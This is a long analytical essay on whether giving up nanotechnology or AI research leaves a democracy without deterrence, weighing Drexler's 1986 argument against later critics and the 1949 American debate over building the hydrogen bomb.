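# Whether Giving Up a Dangerous Technology Leaves a Country Without Deterrence

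## Drexler's argument that suppression at home is disarmament

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler argued that democracies should not try to stop research on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) at home. He wrote that doing so would amount to "unilateral disarmament in a situation where resistance cannot work". People have made similar arguments about other weapons, before and since, saying that a country that gives up a dangerous technology while its rivals carry on will have nothing to deter them with. Drexler's version is worth examining because he gave reasons for it and explicitly compared stopping research at home with a kind of disarmament that he thought might be sensible.

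Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean molecular manufacturing, which is building products atom by atom with machines that could also copy themselves. Nobody had such a machine in 1986. He expected that the first government to get one could build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed, and that AI would speed up the design work. He saw the Soviet Union as the rival and assumed the democracies were ahead, at least in software and biotechnology, so he was warning the countries in the lead not to stop.

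### The argument in five premises

The key passage is in chapter 12, under the heading "Local Suppression". That was Drexler's name for stopping research only in the city, country or alliance where a movement has power. The passage is short, and part of its support is in the chapter before it. Set out in full, the argument rests on five premises:

- A movement against a technology can succeed only where the public holds power, so its success lets a more repressive state take the lead.
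- Whoever holds these technologies can use them to seize and rule territory, while nuclear weapons can only destroy.
- Nothing that the restraining country keeps can deter or defeat a rival with these technologies.
- The restraining country cannot make up the lost time.
- Nobody could verify a worldwide ban, so rivals cannot solve the problem by agreeing to stop together.

The claim about repressive states starts from the fact that campaigners can successfully lobby a parliament but not a dictatorship. The most they can achieve is therefore to stop the work in free countries. Some state beyond their influence then becomes what Drexler called the leading force, meaning whoever develops the technology first. This is plausible, but it depends on the repressive state wanting the technology and being able to develop it. And if one democracy stops while its allies carry on, the lead may pass to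 an ally. The argument is strongest when every capable democracy stops at once, and rather weak for a single middle-sized country.

Drexler treated nuclear weapons differently. He allowed that one could argue for giving them up unilaterally and relying on nonviolent, or at least non-nuclear, resistance. Nuclear weapons can destroy an army and terrify a population, but a conqueror who wants to govern the place still has to send people in, and the inhabitants can fight those people or refuse to work for them. He noted that nuclear weapons had failed to suppress guerrilla wars and social unrest. He therefore thought disarmament combined with resistance made "some degree of sense", a weak endorsement that he hedged further by saying that nuclear weapons cannot rule people "directly". A nuclear power might still rule indirectly, by threatening cities until a government gives in.

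Nanotechnology and AI would remove the conqueror's difficulty. In chapter 11, Drexler described a state that fills its surroundings with tiny surveillance devices and uses speech-understanding AI to listen to everybody, without employing half the population as listeners. It could drug people cheaply or alter their brains. More important for the argument, a state with capable robots and assemblers (Drexler's word for machines that put molecules together) would no longer need people's labour, on which rulers have always depended. A strike would not harm such a state. He therefore claimed that an aggressor with these technologies could conquer and govern, or simply wipe out, even "a nation of Gandhis", and that committed guerrillas with guns would fare no better.

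All of that concerns resistance after an invasion. Drexler says much less about deterrence, which is meant to prevent one. In the passage he compares a country that gives up nuclear weapons with a country that gives up nanotechnology and AI. He doesn't discuss a country that gives up nanotechnology and AI but keeps its nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain or France would have done under the policy he opposed.

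Elsewhere in the chapter, Drexler treats nuclear arsenals as a serious obstacle. One strategy he considers is conquering the world to enforce a ban, and he objects that this would mean occupying hostile powers armed with nuclear weapons, "hardly a safe policy". If nuclear weapons make conquest unsafe for a democracy, they should make it unsafe for a dictatorship too, unless the dictatorship's new technology can destroy them first. Drexler does mention the possibility of "a disarming blow with impunity", but he claims only that nobody could rule it out. For suppression to equal disarmament, the blow would have to be likely to work, or at least the rival would have to think so.

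The claim about lost time depends on how fast a lead would grow. Assemblers that copy themselves could become abundant in days. Engineers could also design weapons before anyone had an assembler to build them. And automated engineering might run a million times faster than human engineers. Under those conditions, Drexler thought, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". He expected the leader to have a temporary but overwhelming advantage, and to use it to stop anyone else from catching up if the outcome of an arms race was in doubt. Later writers call such a position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that one state has enough superiority to impose its will on all others and keep that position.

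These figures are guesses, and much of the argument depends on them. If a year's lead produces only a somewhat better army, a country that held back can watch its rival and start again. Drexler (2006) revised the machinery in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition, writing that tiny self-copying machines would be needlessly complex and that desktop-sized factories would do the job better. But he kept chapter 12, and he still expected the speed the argument needs, with a ten-kilogram factory turning out ten kilograms of products in hours or less.

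### The alternatives he rejected

Suppression at home is one of several strategies Drexler considered in the chapter, and he criticized most of the others too. He briefly dismissed personal restraint, in which individual researchers decline to do the work. He argued that most people already refrain, since most people are not researchers, and that somebody else will carry on.

Drexler found a negotiated worldwide ban more promising. If it could work, it would also solve the campaigners' problem, because a movement in one country could press for a treaty instead of a purely domestic law. He saw two obstacles. One is defining what the treaty forbids. Nuclear weapons require certain isotopes of rare metals, which sets them apart from other activities. But biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. Each step brings medical, military or economic benefits,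 and none is an obvious place to stop.

The other obstacle is verification, which means using inspections, sensors and records to check that every party is keeping an agreement. Reactors and nuclear weapons systems are fairly large, so inspectors can at least limit the size of a secret force. Dangerous replicators (machines that copy themselves) would be microscopic, and software takes up almost no space. Drexler concluded that negotiating and enforcing a ban was "almost impossible". The parties would need constant, intimate access to each other's laboratories and would have to work as closely as if they were running the research together.

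Suppression by force faces the nuclear problem already mentioned. Everyone else would also have to trust the conqueror, a huge technological power, to give up its own research and keep watch over the whole world forever.

Drexler also worried that the opposite course, an all-out effort by the democracies to develop the technology first, could provoke a preventive war, an attack made now because the rival is expected to be stronger later. The democracies couldn't keep such a project secret, with so many people working on it for so many years, and the Soviet leadership might choose to attack while it still could. Racing ahead can therefore get a country attacked, just as falling behind can, so a technological lead shouldn't be assumed to bring security.

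Drexler thought a balance of power was no better, because breakthroughs would come too abruptly for two sides to stay level. He considered joint development with the Soviet Union at greater length, since it would at least keep the two sides equal. But he observed that two gunmen with their weapons drawn on each other are also equal, and whoever shoots first still wins.

Drexler wanted the democracies to keep their lead, behave as unthreateningly as they could, and use the time to build automated defences that he called active shields. He also favoured "selective, intelligently targeted delay", and thought that pressure from activists would be essential to it. He objected to suppression movements partly because they would waste those activists and alienate researchers who might have been their allies. He understood that a local ban on a global danger appeals to people because it feels much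 like stopping a local polluter, which does reduce local pollution.

### What it takes to deter an attack

To deter an attack is to persuade a rival that it would fail or would cost too much. Several terms from nuclear strategy help in judging whether a country without a given weapon can still do this:

- *Deterrence by punishment* means threatening retaliation that would cost more than the attack could gain, as the United States did when it threatened to answer a Soviet nuclear attack with one of its own.
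- *Deterrence by denial* means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for instance by stationing enough troops on a border to rule out a quick seizure of territory.
- *Deterrence in kind* means deterring a weapon by holding the same type of weapon: Soviet nuclear missiles against American ones.
- *Cross-domain deterrence* means threatening to use a different type, such as air strikes in answer to a cyberattack.
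- *Second-strike capability* means having nuclear forces able to survive a first attack and retaliate, such as missile submarines hidden at sea.

A rough calculation shows why the type of weapon matters less than one might think. Suppose that a successful attack is worth V to the rival, and that the rival puts the chance of success at p. Retaliation would cost it C, and the chance that retaliation comes is q. A rival that reckons coolly will attack only if

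p × V > q × C

Denial lowers p, the chance that an attack succeeds, while punishment raises q, the chance of retaliation, or C, the harm retaliation would do to the attacker. Neither requires the defender's weapon to be the same type as the attacker's. To take invented figures, if conquest is worth 100 to the attacker and is 90% likely to succeed, and nuclear retaliation would do 1,000 in harm, then the attacker's expected loss exceeds its expected gain whenever the chance of retaliation is above 9%.

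The formula shows what Drexler's conclusion requires, though real leaders don't calculate this neatly and some have attacked against terrible odds. Giving up a weapon removes deterrence only if nothing the country keeps deters a rival from using that weapon. If the country keeps a nuclear arsenal, the rival's new technology must therefore push q close to zero. It might do so by destroying the arsenal or intercepting whatever the arsenal launches. It might also allow attacks so small or gradual that no government would start a nuclear war over them. This last route seems the easiest, and it doesn't require a disarming strike.

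In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter criticised the habit of confusing deterrence with matching the enemy's bombers and rockets. One outdated atomic bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles, so even a large force might fail to deter. He argued that deterrence depended on being able to strike back after an attack. This weakens Drexler's argument in one way, since a country doesn't have to match its rival's nanotechnology to deter it. But it also supports him, since the missiles a country has kept deter only if they would survive whatever the new technology can do to them.

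Another weakness of punishment is that the victim may not know whom to punish. In *Deterring Emergent Technologies* (2016), Geis and Hailes, both retired US Air Force colonels, asked how the United States could deter attacks with biotechnology, nanotechnology and directed energy. They particularly emphasised denial and identifying the attacker precisely. Immunising a population against a disease, one of the measures they favoured, doesn't require having the disease as a weapon. It may well require the same biology, though, so Drexler has a point that a country that had banned the underlying research, and not just the weapon, could lack the defence. The nanotechnology that Geis and Hailes expected was also far more modest than Drexler's. They foresaw explosives five to ten times more powerful within ten to twenty years, and they thought groups were more likely than states to carry out a catastrophic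 attack.

Drexler's own later writing is hard to reconcile with the idea that a country that falls behind has no deterrent. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) warned that a state that believed it was losing such a race might turn to nuclear options. His example was a high-altitude detonation whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres for hundreds of kilometres around without directly harming people. He offered this as a reason not to race, but if the leading country has to fear such an attack, the country behind it still has some power to deter.

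### Holding back alone, for a time, or together

Drexler's charge of disarmament is aimed at unilateral restraint, where a state or company gives up or slows a technology whatever others do. His premises apply differently to conditional and mutual restraint. Under conditional restraint, a country holds back for a time and resumes if others do not follow, so the danger is that it notices too late that they haven't, or cannot catch up. Under mutual restraint, rivals agree to hold back together, with or without inspection. This leaves no one in the lead as long as everyone complies, so the danger is cheating.

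Drexler (2025), in *Coercive Cooperation*, put illustrative numbers on the choice between two great powers with advanced AI. Cooperation here means seeking a stable arrangement in which both can defend themselves, and the first figure in each pair is the country's own payoff:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| Country cooperates | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| Country seeks domination | 100, −100 | ±100, ±100 |

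A country that cooperates alone does as badly as Drexler's 1986 book suggests. Judged by the payoffs alone, seeking domination is also the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 100 rather than 95 if the rival cooperates, and a gamble rather than a certain loss if the rival seeks domination. The margin of 5 is small, and Drexler argued that states with enough mutual confidence would cooperate anyway, but they would need a reason for that confidence.

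Drexler was pessimistic about verification in 1986, but he now thinks AI can help provide it. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes "structured transparency", negotiated arrangements that reveal particular facts to a rival while protecting other secrets. He still does not support a worldwide ban, which would require checking that no laboratory anywhere is doing forbidden research. He wants rivals to check each other's weapons and defences while AI development continues.

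A historical case can test the rest of the argument only if we know what the country gave up, since it may renounce research, testing, production or use and keep the others. We also need to know what it kept that could still deter or defend, and what harm, if any, came to it. As for its rivals, we need to know what they did, whether they would have done it anyway, and whether anyone could have seen them doing it in time to respond. The answers may support only part of Drexler's argument. For example, a rival might build the forbidden weapon in secret and never dare to use it. Drexler would then be right about the rival's conduct but wrong to call the restraint disarmament.

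## Nanotechnology: a ban debated before the technology existed

Drexler's case against suppression depends on how quickly a lead in molecular manufacturing would turn into military superiority. An ordinary arms factory produces weapons at a steady rate, and doubling that rate means building a second factory, which takes labour, steel and usually years. A molecular factory could build another molecular factory, so the number of factories could keep doubling until raw materials or energy ran out. A government with such factories would do best to spend most of a build-up making more of them and switch to weapons near the end.

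### How much a lag matters

Suppose that two countries have equally good machines and begin with equally small stocks of them. Capacity doubles every T days, and one country starts t days after the other. While both are still doubling, the leader's capacity exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(t/T)

The military significance of a lag depends on how fast capacity doubles. With a doubling time of one day, a ten-day lag gives the leader 2^10, or 1,024, times the follower's capacity. With a doubling time of one year, the same lag gives the leader 2^(10/365), or about 1.02, times the follower's capacity, and a 2% advantage is too small to start a war over.

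| Doubling time | Advantage from a 1-day lag | Advantage from a 10-day lag | Lag that gives 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | raw materials set the limit | raw materials set the limit | 30 minutes |
| 1 day | 2 | 1,024 | 2 days |
| 30 days | 1.02 | 1.26 | 60 days |
| 1 year | 1.002 | 1.02 | 2 years |

The fifteen-minute doubling time in the top row comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper that Mark Gubrud wrote at the University of Maryland. A day has 96 fifteen-minute periods, and after 96 doublings one gram of machines would have about thirteen times the mass of the Earth, so something has to stop the growth much sooner. Gubrud thought a country might reach the limit of its available matter and energy in as little as a day.

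Once the leader hits that limit, the follower starts to catch up. If the two have similar resources, a one-day lag could leave the leader with a full arsenal while the follower has its first machine, but they would be level a day later. Drexler's claim that "a lag of a single day could be fatal" would then hold if the leader attacked within that day and nothing else the follower owned deterred it. Gubrud thought that a few-to-one imbalance might be enough for a successful surprise attack. If it takes four to one, a one-day lag is fatal only when the machines double every twelve hours or faster.

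Gubrud pointed out that it is unrealistic to assume both countries' machines would be equal. If two countries start together, but one's stock of machines doubles every day and the other's every 1.1 days, the first has almost twice as many after ten days. He also expected early machines to be slow and to need special feedstocks and vats of fluid. The first country to have them might spend some time in the situations described in the lower rows of the table while others caught up.

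Drexler wrote his sentence about a single day to show that two countries with the technology could not keep a stable balance. A country that had banned the research would be years behind, and even if doubling took a year, a five-year lag would give the rival a 32-to-1 lead. His argument about a ban could therefore hold even if he was wrong about the single day, but it requires the rival to start doubling, and get well ahead, before the restraining country can notice and restart its research.

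### Drexler's plan for a democratic leader

Drexler wanted the democracies to develop assemblers first and use their lead to build defences. He thought they would need the lead because dangerous replicators would be far easier to design than anything able to stop them, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Dangerous replicators would therefore be possible before defences were, and the democracies would have to keep anyone else from having such replicators until the defences were built.

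It would first work in isolation, behind several walls or in laboratories in space. Its replicators would be unable to survive elsewhere. They might carry a counter that stopped them after a set number of copies, or need a synthetic "vitamin" that nature does not supply.

Next, the leader would give the world limited assemblers. These could make houses, computers or toothbrushes, but ordinary users couldn't reprogram them to make weapons or endless copies of themselves. Drexler hoped that cheap and abundant goods would remove most reasons to steal or reinvent the technology.

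Scientists and engineers would still need assemblers that they could program freely, so he proposed that they use them in sealed laboratories. Each laboratory would be about the size of a thumb, with a working space no wider than a human hair. It would be surrounded by sensors, a diamond shell and a charge that would burn everything inside if anyone tried to break in. It would let out designs but not devices. After a public safety review, limited assemblers could make the approved designs for general use. The leader might also destroy its records of how it had made the first assemblers, so that anyone else would have to work out a method themselves.

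Drexler admitted that all of this would only gain time, since somebody else would eventually succeed independently. The leader would use the time to develop active shields, which would fight dangerous replicators as white blood cells fight bacteria. Engineers and hobbyists would set attackers against defenders inside the sealed laboratories, and promising defences would then be tested in space. Drexler expected automated engineering to be so fast that a one-year lead would allow the equivalent of a million years of design work.

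Drexler expected the leader to use its strength in the meantime to stop its rivals from catching up. His confidence in the shields depends partly on this, because they would then face only what someone could gather in secret, not the resources of half a continent. But he also thought the democracies would be fairly safe from attack as long as they did not threaten any government's control over its own territory. It is hard to see how they could have stopped the Soviet Union from building assemblers without threatening that control, since they would have had to decide what went on in Soviet laboratories.

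Drexler knew so much power would need restraining. He asked for checks and balances and for institutions as open as their mission allowed, perhaps with a role for the Soviets. He suggested that other countries might inspect the design of shields. He also noted that democracies could already destroy continents, and that people live with this because those governments are "fairly tame and stable". But nuclear rivals also restrain one another, and the plan would free the leader from that restraint. The plan assumes that the leading force would behave well, and Drexler acknowledged this when he asked readers to pretend that "the good guys, attempting to be wise" were making its policy.

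The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to prepare society for such technologies, later reworked the idea so that nobody would be in sole control. Its *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes "multipolar" shields, in which the parts monitor one another and can together overpower any part that goes wrong. This design depends less on a leader behaving well, but the monitoring would have to distinguish harmless molecular processes from dangerous ones. The institute wrote that people should be aghast at that degree of surveillance.

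### Nuclear weapons and a race between equals

Gubrud doubted that any country would get the lead that Drexler's plan requires. Universities and companies in many countries were already doing the research that might lead to assemblers. A country that spent very heavily to get there early might gain a few years at most, and others would follow for much less. In that time the leader would have to decide whether to attack powers with large nuclear arsenals. Gubrud expected nuclear weapons to deter such an attack until nanosystems were very refined, and he doubted that politicians would have the nerve to attack even then.

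Drexler left out this case in 1986, in which a country lacks the new technology but has its nuclear weapons. Gubrud took seriously the ways a rival might disarm such a country. Self-copying machines could dig deep shelters for an entire population, perhaps in days, and build interceptors in almost any number. Insect-sized devices could enter missile bases and disable the weapons at a set time. He conceded that a country that relied on a large arsenal and did not develop the technology "could suddenly become vulnerable".

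But a country that gives up nanotechnology could still build more warheads, hide them better and design missiles to get past the interceptors. Gubrud estimated that the world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he thought the United States could make hundreds of thousands using only conventional technology. Radiation might also be particularly damaging to nanomachines. So with enough warning, a country could keep its deterrent for longer without lifting the ban. This is an unattractive way to stay safe, since a policy meant to avoid one dangerous technology could lead to many more nuclear weapons.

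Gubrud was more worried about a race between rough equals. If each lost generation of replicators puts a country behind by roughly two to one, no government can safely let a rival start first. A government that suspects its machines are slightly inferior has a reason to begin early and in secret. During the build-up, opposing forces would mingle in the oceans and in orbit. As these places became more crowded, weapons would need less time to reach their targets, so whoever attacked everywhere at once could destroy much of the other side before it reacted. Swarms of sensors would also make it impossible to hide missile submarines, which nuclear powers rely on for a second strike.

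Gubrud thought the race itself was the danger, and he wanted arms control to prevent it. Drexler had objected that inspectors could never find every laboratory. Gubrud answered that they could look for mass production and its facilities, which would be much harder to hide than research. That would be a good answer if production were slow.

If a country can build up an arsenal in a day, an inspection that finds no weapons may be out of date by the next day. Gubrud himself expected a weak agreement to collapse in a serious crisis.

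### Joy's call for relinquishment and the replies

In April 2000, Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea of giving up the research to a wide public with an article in the magazine *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us*. Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were worse than twentieth-century weapons because their products could copy themselves and because small groups could use the technologies without rare materials or large facilities. He called for relinquishment, meaning giving up whole lines of research that were too dangerous to pursue.

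Joy thought Drexler's proposal for active shields was naive. He argued that a shield able to destroy replicators everywhere might also attack the living world, much as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He also doubted that anyone could build shields in time.

It isn't always clear whether Joy had mutual or unilateral restraint in mind. He described mutual restraint when he wrote about humanity agreeing as a species, with scientists taking an ethical oath and reporting violations, and verification on an unprecedented scale that covered companies as well as governments. But his model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he praised for being unilateral and without preconditions. His critics mostly argued that a worldwide ban would fail and leave only the responsible countries holding back.

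In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More put the chances of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. He claimed that "unilateral relinquishment means unilateral disarmament" and wanted open societies to speed up development instead. His conclusion is close to Drexler's from 1986, but he gave less argument for it. He did not ask whether a country's existing weapons would still deter its rivals. He also worried about hateful individuals, whom deterrence may not stop whatever technology a country has.

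The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, agreed that the dangers were real. But Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, objected that miniaturisation in many fields was leading to nanotechnology, so a government could not close it down like a single project. He argued that a broad ban would stop medical treatments along with weapons. It would also drive the work underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and others who ignore rules. That seems more plausible for genetic engineering than for molecular manufacturing, which Gubrud expected to take billions of dollars and many teams of specialists. An outlaw state might manage it, but a small group probably couldn't, at least at first.

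Kurzweil did accept narrower limits. Researchers could agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, or machines that carry their own copying instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the machines would have to receive those instructions from a secure central server. Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up, estimating their damage at less than 0.1% of the benefit people get from computers and networks. The comparison is too favourable to the defenders, because people can usually repair a computer after a virus has got through. Kurzweil replied that a deadlier threat would provoke a stronger response. That is probably true, but the response might still come too late.

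Glenn Reynolds, a Foresight board member, made the most useful of these objections in his reply to Joy, part of which Foresight Institute's *Dangers of Nanotech "Relinquishment"* reprints. Reynolds thought that dangerous uses might have the advantage while the technology was young, but that a mature technology could probably contain them. He argued that limits on research might delay defences and so lengthen "the window of vulnerability".

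Whether the window gets longer depends on who holds back. It opens when somebody can build the weapon and closes when a defence is ready. If everyone stops, both dates move, and the window need not get longer. If one country stops and its rival carries on, the window still opens when the rival can build the weapon, but the country's own defences arrive later. Reynolds's argument is therefore strong against a unilateral ban on research, but much weaker against a ban on weapons that allows defensive research. He and Dave Kopel also cited the Soviet germ programme as a warning that rivals may cheat.

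### Altmann's limits on nearer weapons

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann considered narrower bans in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005). He set molecular manufacturing aside and examined weapons that armed forces might have in a decade or more, such as tiny robots and guns without metal. Preventive arms control prohibits a weapon before anyone deploys it, because governments find it much harder to give up weapons they already have. Altmann judged each possible weapon by its effects on treaties and the laws of war, on military stability, and on people and society. He proposed limits in seven areas, including armed autonomous vehicles, space weapons, and new chemical and biological agents.

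Drexler had objected that research leads to nanotechnology in small steps, with no natural place to stop. Altmann answered by choosing limits that an inspector could check from the outside. He would have banned mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres, both civilian and military, with exceptions for uses such as surgery and inspecting narrow pipes. He would also have banned self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres. Inspectors would carry microscopes, but they wouldn't need to know how a machine worked or how autonomous it was. The size limit is arbitrary, but that matters less if both sides can measure it.

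Altmann also thought the United States could safely hold back first. He estimated that it was spending four to ten times as much on military nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined, so it was probably racing against itself. If it gave up the most dangerous applications, others would not threaten it with them "for a considerable time", and it could use that time to negotiate binding treaties. If it carried on, exports and imitation would help its enemies get the same weapons.

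Drexler and Altmann both assumed that democracies were ahead, but they drew opposite conclusions. Much of their disagreement depends on the doubling time. If a rival could go from its first machine to a decisive arsenal in days, a country would take a great risk by holding back until its lead was gone. If the weapons are made in ordinary factories, the country can watch its rivals and start again when it has to. Altmann also asked for less, since civilian research and much military research would continue, and the country would keep most of the knowledge it needed to restart.

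His argument is limited because spending is a rough measure of a lead and the figures come from the early 2000s. Altmann also accepted that lasting security would require agreements with verification. He thought that inspections thorough enough to detect such small weapons might be incompatible with the secrecy armies depend on, and that countries would gradually have to rely less on national armed forces and more on international law.

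### What became of the technology

In 2000 Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers would quite likely come within twenty years, but it did not. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), the grant-maker's notes of an interview, describes two stages of what Drexler by then called atomically precise manufacturing. An early machine would work in liquid and build with biological molecules, rather like a 3D printer accurate to a nanometre. The mature version would be a dry nanofactory, perhaps the size of a desktop, that could make hard materials such as diamond and the parts of another nanofactory. Drexler thought machinery made of hard materials was simple to design but "not yet possible" to make. He did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised effort might achieve them.

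Those ten years ended in January 2025. As far as is publicly known, nobody had built a nanofactory by late 2026. Foresight's chapter on multipolar shields, written after the COVID-19 pandemic began, describes this level of nanotechnology as probably many years away. Much of what people now call nanotechnology is materials science and the making of very small devices, which do not involve the self-copying factories that the arms race arithmetic depends on.

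Drexler's views on security changed as well. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a book he co-wrote, contains a scenario, now on the Foresight Institute's website, in which the danger comes from friendly countries. Japan builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret. This barely delays anyone, and a French laboratory soon builds an assembler on somewhat different principles. The great powers are allies, but commercial rivalry keeps the research secret, and military planners have to consider what other countries could do rather than what they intend. They keep finding ways for whichever country is ahead to strike first safely. Defences seem possible, but it seems they could not be ready in time.

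The scenario is fiction, so it is evidence only of what Drexler had come to worry about. Still, it fits badly with the 1986 plan, because in the scenario secrecy does not protect the lead and democratic allies end up preparing to attack each other. By 2025 Drexler was recommending cooperation between rivals, which is even further from that plan. He seems to have given up on the idea of a leader that stops everyone else from catching up, though he still hopes for defences that threaten nobody.

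### What an unbuilt weapon can show

No country has had molecular manufacturing to give up, and no rival has gained from another's restraint, so the absence of any disaster is not evidence that a ban would have been safe. It is evidence against the urgency that both sides of the debate claimed. If a democracy had banned work on self-copying assemblers in 1986 but left ordinary chemistry and biology alone, it would, as far as anyone knows, have lost no deterrent by 2026, because no rival acquired such assemblers. A broad ban of the kind Kurzweil feared could have prevented a good deal of medical progress in the same period.

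Nobody could have known this in 1986, though, and governments have to decide before they know how a technology will turn out. If Drexler was right in 2015 that a focused effort might succeed within ten years, nanofactories may not exist today partly because no government tried hard enough. A ban in the democracies could then have mattered a great deal if a rival had made the effort. The history of nanotechnology doesn't show whether a rival would have made it, whether anyone would have noticed in time, or whether nuclear weapons would have deterred the rival from attacking.

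## The hydrogen bomb: a proposal to forgo it, 1949 to 1955

The United States and the Soviet Union both built hydrogen bombs, whereas nobody has built a molecular factory. American officials debated whether to hold back before deciding to go ahead, so nobody can observe what restraint would have led to. But the dates and sizes of the American and Soviet tests are public, and from them one can estimate how far behind the United States would have fallen if it had held back.

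An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, which people in 1949 called the Super, uses an atomic bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their atoms fuse. The main fuel, deuterium, is cheap. Adding more of it makes a bigger explosion, and the only limit is what an aircraft or ship can carry.

At the end of the Second World War, most American atomic scientists thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build an atomic bomb. It tested one in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The test still surprised nearly everyone in Washington, the physicist Herbert York (1975) recalled in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. Many Americans had counted on their nuclear monopoly to make up for the larger communist armies.

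In October Lewis Strauss urged his colleagues on the five-member Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, to respond with an intensive effort to build the Super. The commission asked for advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs.

### The committee's advice

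The General Advisory Committee reported on 30 October 1949. All eight members who attended opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, but they wanted to improve the rest of the arsenal. They called for studies of how to produce more plutonium and enriched uranium, and for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. They also strongly favoured "boosted" bombs, in which a little fusion fuel makes a fission bomb more efficient.

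They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. York thought they could hardly have been more positive, given what anyone knew in 1949. They added that only a full test would show whether a design worked.

These scientists had not always opposed the weapon, and *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how their views changed. Oppenheimer and the physicist Enrico Fermi had supported work on the Super during the war, turned against it in late 1945, and supported it again from 1947 until the autumn of 1949.

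The committee disagreed about what kind of promise the United States should make. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop the hydrogen bomb. In their annex to the report, they wrote that it might become a weapon of genocide and should never be produced. They hoped that the American example would help to limit war. They accepted that the Soviet Union might build the bomb anyway, but thought an American programme would not deter it. If the Soviets used the bomb, they wrote, "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective".

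This sounds odd, since the majority expected the Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. But much of that energy is wasted on ground that the explosion has already destroyed. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so the area grows as

(energy ratio)^(2/3)

A bomb with 100 times the energy therefore devastates about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy devastates 100 times the area. The majority put the increase in area at 20 to 100 times. A country with a few hundred atomic bombs could do as much damage as a country with a few Supers, although it would need many more aircraft to reach their targets.

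Retaliation doesn't have to match the attack to deter it. A bigger bomb would do more damage to the attacker, but if atomic bombs would already destroy the attacker's main cities, the extra destruction adds little deterrence.

Fermi and his fellow physicist I. I. Rabi signed a separate annex. They condemned the Super in stronger language than the majority used, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their policy was less absolute. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. There would be no inspectors, but Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that existing instruments could detect a test by another power, and no country could be confident of having the weapon without testing it.

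They also wrote that the existing stockpile was enough to retaliate for the "production or use" of a Super. Retaliation for its use was believable, but no president was likely to start an atomic war because another country had built one. The realistic penalty for breaking the pledge was therefore that the United States would build one too. Galison and Bernstein found that Fermi had reluctantly accepted this.

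### The case for going ahead

The commission split three to two against the Super. Its chairman, David Lilienthal, sent Truman the members' memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), in November. All five commissioners accepted that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test, and that making Supers might not greatly increase the area it could devastate by 1956, compared with putting the same effort into atomic bombs. Commissioner Henry Smyth, who voted against the Super, noted that a decision to wait is easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He favored conditional restraint, with an early review if new talks on controlling atomic weapons failed.

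Gordon Dean, who voted with Strauss, thought that renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and might shake the confidence of Western European allies. He also thought Soviet leaders might be more cautious if they knew that one American weapon could obliterate Moscow. But even Dean and Strauss recommended that the United States first approach Moscow secretly about international controls, and go ahead with the bomb if that failed.

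Two weeks later Strauss made his own case without that step. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He did not expect "a government of atheists" to hold back on moral grounds, and he thought the Soviets might have started work on the bomb years earlier. He also saw a difficulty with any plan to wait and see, because if the United States renounced the bomb and later changed its mind during a crisis, the Soviet Union might take the reversal as a sign of hostile intent.

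The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, wrote on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They added, probably correctly, that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it. They gave no direct argument that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. They listed some military advantages of the weapon, such as more destruction from the same amount of ore, but did not explain what the Soviet Union could do with a Super that it could not be deterred from doing by American atomic bombs.

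The physicist Edward Teller, the most consistent supporter of the Super, told Fermi in 1945 that if the weapon was possible, Americans could only delay it by some years. After Truman's decision, he tried to recruit other scientists by warning that the country might fall dangerously behind. According to York, the advocates believed that forgoing the bomb would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Drexler later wrote something very similar about nanotechnology and AI.

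Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him. Acheson talked at length with Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why the Soviets would follow an American example. His assistant for atomic energy, Gordon Arneson, recalled in an interview for the Truman Library that Acheson's advisers all thought there "really wasn't any choice".

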